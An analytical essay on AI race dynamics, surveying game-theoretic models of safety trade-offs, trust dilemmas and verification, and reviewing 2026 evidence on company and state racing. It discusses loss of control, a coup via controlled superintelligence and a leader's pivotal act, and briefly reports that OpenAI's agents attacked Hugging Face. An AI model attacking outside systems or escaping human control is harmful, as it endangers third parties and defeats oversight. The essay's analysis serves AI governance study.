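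The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will change the result, but a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if it sees a rival close behind.

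Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge in this model. If the winner's advantage is 0.4 and *µ* is 0.5, the risk is 59% when two teams know each other's capability and 76% when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when both capability and enmity matter little, and to keep it secret when either matters a lot, though they note that secrecy could make it harder for the teams to trust one another.

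Commercial competition can have a similar effect. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preliminary paper without peer review, models two equally good companies choosing when to release an AI that gets safer as they work on it. The first to release gets more of the market, so both release earlier than is best for society, and additional companies make this worse. Qi recommends minimum safety standards and argues that compulsory waiting periods would backfire, because companies would submit less finished systems to start the wait sooner. That argument is doubtful, because an equal wait for everyone reduces the profits of going first and going second by the same proportion, which gives companies no new reason to hurry.

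### When a small advantage does not guarantee victory

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dispute the conclusion that public knowledge is usually dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If the leader's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is:

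*1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))*

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever its score. When *m* is 5, a side whose score is 0.2 higher has a 73% chance of winning. In the limit as *m* goes to infinity, the side with the higher score is certain to win, and both sides choose the same safety levels as in the original model.

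Luck reduces the benefit of cutting corners. The effects are clear when two sides know each other's capability and the winner's advantage is 0.8. The rows for *m* = 5 come from solving Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations numerically.

| Lead (*D*) | Decisiveness (*m*) | Leader's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Infinite | 0.25 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.58 | 59% | 47% |
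| 0.8 | Infinite | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 78% | 12% |

A larger lead still makes the leader more careful, but it no longer guarantees a safe result. In the last row the leader is completely safe, yet the follower wins 22% of the time with an AI that is more likely than not to cause a disaster. A leader planning a pivotal act in such a race would need a larger lead than the original model implies.

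Luck also affects whether making capabilities public makes a race more dangerous. The two sides may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when the race is very decisive. In one simulation, with a winner's advantage of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above 6. When *m* is 6, a side whose score is 0.1 higher has about a 65% chance of winning.

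In both models, it is safest for neither side to know even its own capability, but this is hardly a policy anyone could adopt. In 2026, AI companies can compare their own AI models with their rivals' public ones, but unreleased models remain secret, so the companies' situation is somewhere between private and public knowledge.

During the Cold War, private knowledge increased the danger. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union was producing missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. But the United States believed it was behind and rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

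The launch of Sputnik had the opposite effect. It showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases illustrate the two effects of information, but they are weak evidence for the model because they show more about how fast the countries worked than about how much safety they gave up.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) expect a decisive race if companies can reach very powerful AI just by using more chips and data with known methods. If many different methods might work, luck will matter more. The lead among American companies has changed often, which suggests that a small advantage has not guaranteed the next victory. That could change if AI began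 to automate most AI research.

Competitors' beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could make states cut safety measures to pursue an advantage that does not exist.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the original model, only the winner's AI can do harm. When the lead is 0.2 and the winner's advantage is 0.8, the follower would have a 95% chance of causing a disaster, but this does not matter because the follower never finishes. A real follower might test a dangerous system while the leader was still making its own system safe.

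Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let both sides affect the risk:

*overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety*

If *γ* is 1, only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster, as before. If it is 0.5, both sides' levels matter equally. Suppose that neither side knows any capabilities, the winner's advantage is 0.8, and both sides would choose a safety level of 0.5 if *γ* were 1. If *γ* is 0.5, they choose 0.3 instead, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%.

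The 2022 draft calls this moral hazard. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions, but some of the benefit now goes to its rival if the rival wins, and each side can rely partly on the other's precautions. Countries have a similar reason to leave cutting carbon emissions to others. The loser also tends to be the weaker side, which often takes greater risks to catch up, so giving it more influence over the result increases the danger further.

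A larger lead is less useful in this situation. The leader's safety work does not make the follower's AI safer, however careful the leader is. The leader has to stop the follower or persuade it to be careful before the follower runs a dangerous test, which may happen well before the follower catches up.

The follower may even become more reckless as it falls behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

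A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A follower that strongly opposes the leader may use a crude version of its technology at once, instead of waiting to learn more, if that version has a good chance of winning. The leader may then use its own technology sooner, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can get the same power from a version it understands better, which lowers the overall risk.

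If the crude version is unlikely to work, or the follower does not much mind losing, the follower waits. The risk is then lower when the leader is clearly ahead. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk is often lowest when the follower has little chance of winning even by cutting corners.

A moderate lead over an uncooperative rival could therefore be more dangerous than a tie or a very large lead. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might sometimes make the world safer by helping the follower catch up or the leader get further ahead. But they think reducing the hostility between the two may be better, since greater hostility never lowers the risk in their model.

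### When safer technology does not reduce the risk

In the original model, reducing the capability a team must give up for a given level of safety has much the same effect as a larger lead. If a breakthrough halved that amount, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 0.8 could raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5.

Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can also make a disaster more likely, because states may respond by using more powerful versions. In one of their examples, the winner's advantage is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back while one is ahead, and use only a weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have. An improvement that reduces this chance from just above 20% to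 just below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

Once states are using the most powerful versions of their technology, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to increase the risk when it is good enough to make states switch to those versions, but not good enough to make the technology safe. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most powerful versions already, so making their technology safer is more likely to help.

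The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lets users explore a similar problem, in which researchers find a cheap way to align many but not all AI systems and share it with every company and government. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without a strategy for how people use it.

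Helping the more careful competitor may not work either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects a race in which each actor divides its spending between safety and performance. In its model, subsidies for safety-conscious actors do not reliably make the race safer when those actors are only slightly more careful than their competitors. A government could therefore increase a company's lead without making a disaster less likely.

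These results bear on one way Greenblatt and Larsen's company might stop its competitors, which is to give them a solution to alignment that takes few resources to use. If the competitors were about to use dangerous AI anyway, even a partial solution would probably help. But if fear of losing control was holding them back, a partial solution might persuade them to go ahead, leaving the leader less time to finish its own work.

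## When is racing the rational choice for a state?

A state has reason to race if it does better by racing whatever its rival does. It may also race because it expects its rival to cheat, even though it would prefer both sides to hold back. To prevent a race in the first case, a government has to change what its rival stands to gain or lose, while in the second it may be enough to convince the rival that it will keep its word.

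### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that dates from the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In an AI race, defecting means racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a state these payoffs on the view of those who favour racing:

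| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and since the rival has the same payoffs, both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back.

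In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each state likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one to hold back:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 5 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

In this case, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither state gains by being the only one to change course. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other.

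### Which belief changes which payoff

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the first table to the second in three steps, each changing one payoff. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Belief added at each step | Neither races | State races alone | Both race | State holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race greatly increases the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
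| The winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is feasible and brings large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The extra danger alone does not change a state's best choice, because the state still prefers 4 to 3 and 1 to 0. The race is therefore more harmful but no less likely. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this danger only when both states race, although a state racing alone would also give up safety. If they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone, the game could have become a trust dilemma at this step.

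Doubts about the value of winning lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state still does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back. Even a slight chance that the rival will race is therefore a reason to race.

Only the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research, common rules and a lower risk of war, produce a trust dilemma. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the state expects 5*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above one third. Adding these benefits is also the hardest step to justify with evidence, because the payoff of 5 depends on an agreement that nobody has yet made.

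In all four versions, a state that is certain its rival will race does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race in reality, because they think no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. Their case for restraint is therefore weakest against uncooperative rivals, the ones that set the leader's deadline. They allow one exception, which is that human extinction may be so much worse than a rival's DSA that a state might do better by holding back even while its rival races.

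### How dangerous would AI have to be?

A post on LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a test for telling the two games apart. Suppose that the rival has stopped and a state is deciding whether to build superintelligence alone. Success would be worth *W*, doom would cost *D*, and the chance of doom is *q*. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and the payoff is 0. The state does better by holding back if:

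*q > W ÷ (W + D)*

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to exceed 50% before racing stops being rational. That threshold falls to 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The test is whether a state would still race if its rival stopped. The cost of losing does not affect the answer, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. Fear of losing is a reason to race against a rival that is racing, but it cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. So if a government says it must race because defeat would be terrible, its reason for racing is that it does not trust its rival to stop.

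The value of winning is harder to estimate. One commenter on the post pointed out that an individual leader might see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death, which would make *W* enormous for that person. The author doubted that government officials think this way, though the heads of AI companies might.

### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

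A rival that understands what superintelligence could do will see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. It can steal the leader's work and keep up if security is poor, but may have to use force if security is good. Katzke and Futerman can find only three reasons a rival might do neither. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs huge data centres. Or the rival might think it was about to win, but this would require a race so close that the leader had no time left for safety.

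The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage would arise only if AI improved too suddenly for rivals to keep up or intervene, and sudden progress would leave little time to develop methods of control.

Even if a superintelligence stayed under human control, whoever controlled it could use it to overthrow the government that wanted it. The company, official or security agency in charge would have as great an advantage over its own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. If the United States raced to protect democracy from China, it might lose its own democracy as a result.

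Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, but their own example shows that danger alone may not stop a state from building superintelligence. In that example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If an agreement could reduce the chance that China builds from 20% to 5%, the United States would do better by holding back.

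The argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly and overwhelm every army. Someone who expects a gradual advantage, or who thinks control will be easy, can reject it. The danger of a coup may also matter less to a government than to its citizens, because the officials who decide to race may expect to hold the power themselves.

The two governments would also have to judge the danger similarly. Suppose the United States faces a trust dilemma, but China thinks control is easy and so faces a prisoner's dilemma. China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States will race too because it knows this.

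### A lead calms the leader and tempts the laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to pause. Their paper, a preprint without peer review, builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model but lets a catastrophe be much worse than losing. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The model has five quantities:

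- the capability gap *Δ* between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 to 1
- the cost *C* of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- the technological uncertainty *σ*, which determines how much luck matters
- the safety level *s*, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*Δ* ÷ *σ*)). If only one state races, it gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability.

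Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*. A state pauses in response to a rival that pauses if:

*C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × P ÷ (1 − s) − 1*

It pauses even though its rival is racing if:

*C ≥ s × W × (e^B − 1) × P ÷ (1 − s) − 1*

With an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

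| Capability gap | State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 1.59 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Leader | At any cost | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | Laggard | 3.56 | 16.4 |

The laggard must fear catastrophe much more than the leader does to choose to pause, because it has more to gain from racing. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. Racing while the laggard pauses would raise this only to 97%. The laggard could raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader paused.

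The thresholds produce four outcomes. In what Roussel and colleagues call preemption, both states race. In the trust world, both may race or both may pause, depending on what they expect of each other. In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In safe harmony, both pause. The outcome depends on the cost of a catastrophe and on the gap:

| Cost of catastrophe | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
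|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 10 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

A lead can therefore make it easier or harder to get both states to pause. At a cost of 5, equal states need to trust each other to pause, but a clear leader will pause anyway, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. At a cost of 2, equal states could agree to pause, but if one had a clear lead, it would pause while the laggard tried to overtake it.

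If one unit of capability again corresponds to 9 months, a gap of 0.2 is a lead of less than two months, and a 4-month lead is a gap of about 0.44. With a 4-month lead, the leader would pause whatever its rival did. The laggard would have only a 5% chance of winning if it raced, but it would still race unless the loss from a catastrophe were greater than about 4.1. Even a state with a comfortable lead may therefore have to do its safety work while a rival races.

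### How far the result depends on the assumptions

For equal states, changing one assumption at a time moves the thresholds a long way:

| Assumption changed | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 8.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.58 | 21 |

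Greater uncertainty favours pausing because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. A more dangerous race makes it easier for both sides to hold back together but much harder for one side to hold back alone. The model ties speed to risk, so a rival that takes more risks also moves faster.

The model's most serious weakness is its meaning of "pause". Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a moratorium, but in their formulas a state that pauses keeps competing with complete safety and may still win. If both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, so the model describes a careful race better than a halt.

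Suppose instead that both states agree to a real halt, in which neither builds anything while both keep the agreement. Suppose also that each considers this outcome halfway between winning and losing, and that a state that breaks the agreement is certain to win. Breaking it is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, compared with 0.5 for keeping it, so both states would keep it if *C* were above 2.33, whatever the gap between them. This threshold is lower than the 3.56 that a laggard 0.2 behind needs in the model, because a halt saves the laggard from almost certain defeat. A halt is harder for the leader to accept, because it gives up an 88% chance of a safe win. A leader that wants its rival to stop may therefore have to offer to stop as well, instead of asking the rival to let it finish safely.

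The model also has only two players, who each make one decision. Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would be less attractive with more players, and that both the choices and the risk would change if the loser kept building after the race. They think uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause more stable. They treat each state as a single rational actor, but an American government also has to think about the next election.

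### When two countries can only accelerate or not

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler game. Two identical countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. Both countries have the same information and the same beliefs about the risks.

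An example with invented numbers shows how such a game can change. Suppose *A* is 10 and *B* is 4, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. If the winner has accelerated, the extra danger lowers the value of the outcome by *K* for both countries.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the baseline | 7 | 5.5 − 0.75*K* |
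| Country accelerates | 8.5 − 0.75*K* | 7 − *K* |

If *K* is below 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *K* is between 2 and 6, they face a trust dilemma, in which each accelerates only if the other does. A country adds less danger by accelerating when its rival already is, so it tolerates a larger *K* than it would if it were accelerating alone. If *K* is above 6, neither has a reason to accelerate.

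Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The researchers expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, considers risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

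Assuming that one country will certainly build AGI rules out a successful halt, and assuming that the governments share the same beliefs rules out the case where only one of them is frightened. Both assumptions make the game easier to understand, but they leave out much of what diplomats would have to argue about.

### When each side can stop at any time

In reality, developers can reconsider every month whether to continue. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a working paper by economists at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both, and this risk does not fall as the technology advances. The firms could also stand for countries.

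If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends, provided the danger eventually outweighs the gain from advancing. It ends somewhere between the level of technology where a monopolist would stop and the level where a firm would stop even if it could pull ahead of a stationary rival. At that upper level, a firm can safely stop first, because its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

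An example from Fudenberg and Koh shows how much rivalry can raise the risk of disaster. Two firms develop a technology whose risk of disaster per unit of time is 0.2 × e^(0.4*t*) at level *t*. If the firms split the market equally whatever they do, they stop at level 1.0, by which point the chance of disaster is 22%. If a firm can win customers by being ahead, they stop between levels 1.9 and 3.5, by which point the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%. In one equilibrium, both firms reach 3.5.

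These figures come from chosen parameters and do not predict the risk from AI, but they show that rational competitors might eventually stop and still accept far more danger than they would without rivalry. In the model, no firm ever wins outright, and one that falls behind earns less but never faces conquest. A state that expected the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would have more reason to continue. It would also have less reason to trust a stop, since a government that shuts down a project can often restart it.

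The result changes if news of a stop arrives late, because the firm that stops first falls further behind while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When news is fast enough, Fudenberg and Koh find that under a further condition on profits both firms always stop, but they may overshoot the upper limit because each would like to wait until it is sure the other has stopped. The expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

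They also allow each firm to suspect that its rival will never stop, which makes it very much like an uncooperative rival. In a version with constant risk, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- If trust is low, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster.
- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

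Two rational firms can race to the worst outcome even if neither is uncooperative, because each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops racing.

### What verification would change

Verification lets states check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. This gives each side a reason to expect restraint from the other, though it does not alter the payoffs of a trust dilemma. Verification does not have to be perfect, because a state can prefer restraint without being certain that its rival will comply. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, a state holds back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for holding back alone, so a state needs only a little more than a one in nine chance. States need less trust when a race would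 be much worse for them than mutual restraint.

Verification can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if a state that finds its rival cheating can respond in time. In the first table, a state that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices, but 2 if its rival notices early and starts racing too. Restraint gets it 3, so cheating is worse on average if the chance of early detection is above 50%. A game with only one decision gives the rival no chance to respond, so the one-round models may make restraint look harder than it is.

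The time inspectors need to detect cheating also affects the required lead. Suppose a leader 4 months ahead stops to do safety work under an agreement, and its rival secretly carries on. If inspectors take 6 months to discover this, the rival will be 2 months ahead by then. If they take 1 month, the leader will still be 3 months ahead. The smaller the lead, the faster inspections need to be. But Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can also give each side a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which prevents both from stopping at the same time.

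Inspections may also reveal secrets that a rival could use in a war. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but if they see too much, a state may prefer an arms race.

Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes a treaty on military AI in general unlikely, but they are more hopeful about one on superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no part of the economy would depend on it yet. States could keep their training computers apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little about the military systems. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further evidence.

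This is convincing for the data centres but less so for what happens inside them, which satellites cannot show. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or methods for training AI across many smaller sites, would make such a project harder to find. A limit on computing power would be easier to verify than a promise about how it is used.

They think an agreement would need little enforcement, because a rational state would not want to break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious, and think that enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps respond to quite small violations, to make cheating less attractive. Severe economic sanctions are one possibility, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals. Their view is more plausible if governments disagree about the danger. Inspectors can show that a government is cheating, but they cannot make it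 want to stop if it thinks AI is safe. Rivals might then threaten sabotage instead.

### What nobody can yet measure

Most of the quantities in these models describe events that have not happened. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk they assign to racing on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Those answers are compatible with figures other than 15%, and they do not show how the risk differs between a state that races and one that is careful. Yet the threshold for mutual restraint falls from 2.9 at a 5% risk to 0.58 at a 30% risk.

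Nobody can directly observe the harm from a catastrophe or the winner's advantage either, because both depend on what a government values. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see loss of control as more harmful since 2023. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weak evidence of how much advantage a government would give up, because a government can pay for a safety institute and still be unwilling to let its rival win.

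The capability gap is the easiest quantity to estimate, but published estimates still differ by several months, and no one knows how many months correspond to a gap of 0.2 in the model. It is also unclear how much luck will matter.

Each government also has to guess how its rival would fill in the same table. That may depend on the unknown private views of a few people, and small differences in those views can change the decision. With a gap of 0.2, a laggard will race against a leader that has paused if it considers a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good, but will pause if it considers a catastrophe four times as bad.

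## Is a race to be first under way?

As of early December 2026, the leading AI companies are clearly racing to sell better products, and some are probably racing to build AGI. There is much less evidence that any government is racing for the power to override the others. People call all of these contests "the AI race", but fierce competition is a race in the strict sense only if the actors speed up and give up some safety to be first.

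| Contest | What the competitors want | What would show a race |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Customers, revenue and investment | Hurried releases and less testing |
| AGI | To build it before anyone else | A stated aim of being first, money concentrated on the most capable models, cuts to safety work |
| Dominance | A capability that would let them override their rivals | State funding on a wartime scale, secrecy, plans for using the advantage |

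An actor can take part in all three contests, because the same chips and models are useful in each. A new data centre is therefore weak evidence about which of them its owner is in.

### Products and revenue

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of technology companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money, with almost nothing to restrain them. Dario Amodei, who runs one of those companies, partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" that makes the dangers of AI worse.

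A lot of money is at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest flotation in history, on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also kept releasing products while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay and that two more models followed ten days before the flotation.

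No AI company seems to hold first place for long. Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI products have few network effects, the advantages a service gains simply from having more users. Customers can switch to a cheaper or faster model, and the companies change places in the rankings every month. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry its releases, even though no single release ends the contest.

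Rivals in this contest also trade with each other. In August OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to a coding tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies made a new agreement in December, with stronger protections for the models and their outputs. Musk had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI is behaving like a business that wants customers, even hostile ones, rather than a project hiding a decisive weapon.

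The effect on safety is harder to judge. In October Amodei said that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers recorded 77% more weeks of work on safety and alignment in September than in January. Much of the increase came after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Both companies are describing their own conduct, and a 77% rise means little without the starting figure. But these reports are evidence that competition is not making companies cut safety work everywhere.

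### The contest for AGI

For years, American AI executives have cited China as a reason to hurry. Mateusz quotes several of them in an early 2025 examination of the case for racing, done at the research group Convergence Analysis. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made similar arguments. But fear of falling behind China doesn't always lead to support for a national race, since Wang and Schmidt later helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against an American project to win lasting dominance.

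Amodei's position is also mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic is trying to start a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract talented people and are copied by other companies. He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

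Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that this encourages others to do both. If so, Anthropic meets most of the definition, since it wants to be ahead and accepts that this makes AI develop faster. Amodei would dispute that Anthropic gives up safety to get ahead.

Companies can speed up a race to AGI even if none of them announces that it wants to win. OpenAI, for example, writes that its reports on AI doing AI research should not be taken as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. But it is getting closer. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

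In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest call for a government race. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission's report for citing no evidence that China's government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The recommendation shows that some American advisers wanted a race, but it was only advice, and it is poor evidence of China's intentions.

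The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson quote its reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This describes a contest over a whole industry more than a race to build AGI.

The administration also appears willing to give up some safety for speed. Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to bring AI into various systems, and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is very close to the definition of a race, although Hegseth was talking about using AI in the military, not building AGI.

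Some of this language serves domestic purposes. Lobbyists cited a race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which they wanted partly because differing state rules would slow companies down. A politician or company that wants less regulation has a reason to say there is a race whether or not one exists.

### What does China want?

Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party about whether it wanted AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). AI was one of many priorities, and the party seemed mostly interested in particular uses of it. The party did want China to lead in AI and gain economic, political and military strength from it. Those aims would be enough for a serious rivalry, but they don't amount to seeking complete world domination.

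Chinese companies' behaviour somewhat supports this view. They have published the weights of many of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought those models could decide who ruled the world. Researchers also still move between the two countries. But companies publish weights for commercial reasons, and a follower loses less than a leader by giving its models away. The government could also stop publication once the models became more dangerous.

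The newer evidence is mostly diplomatic. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

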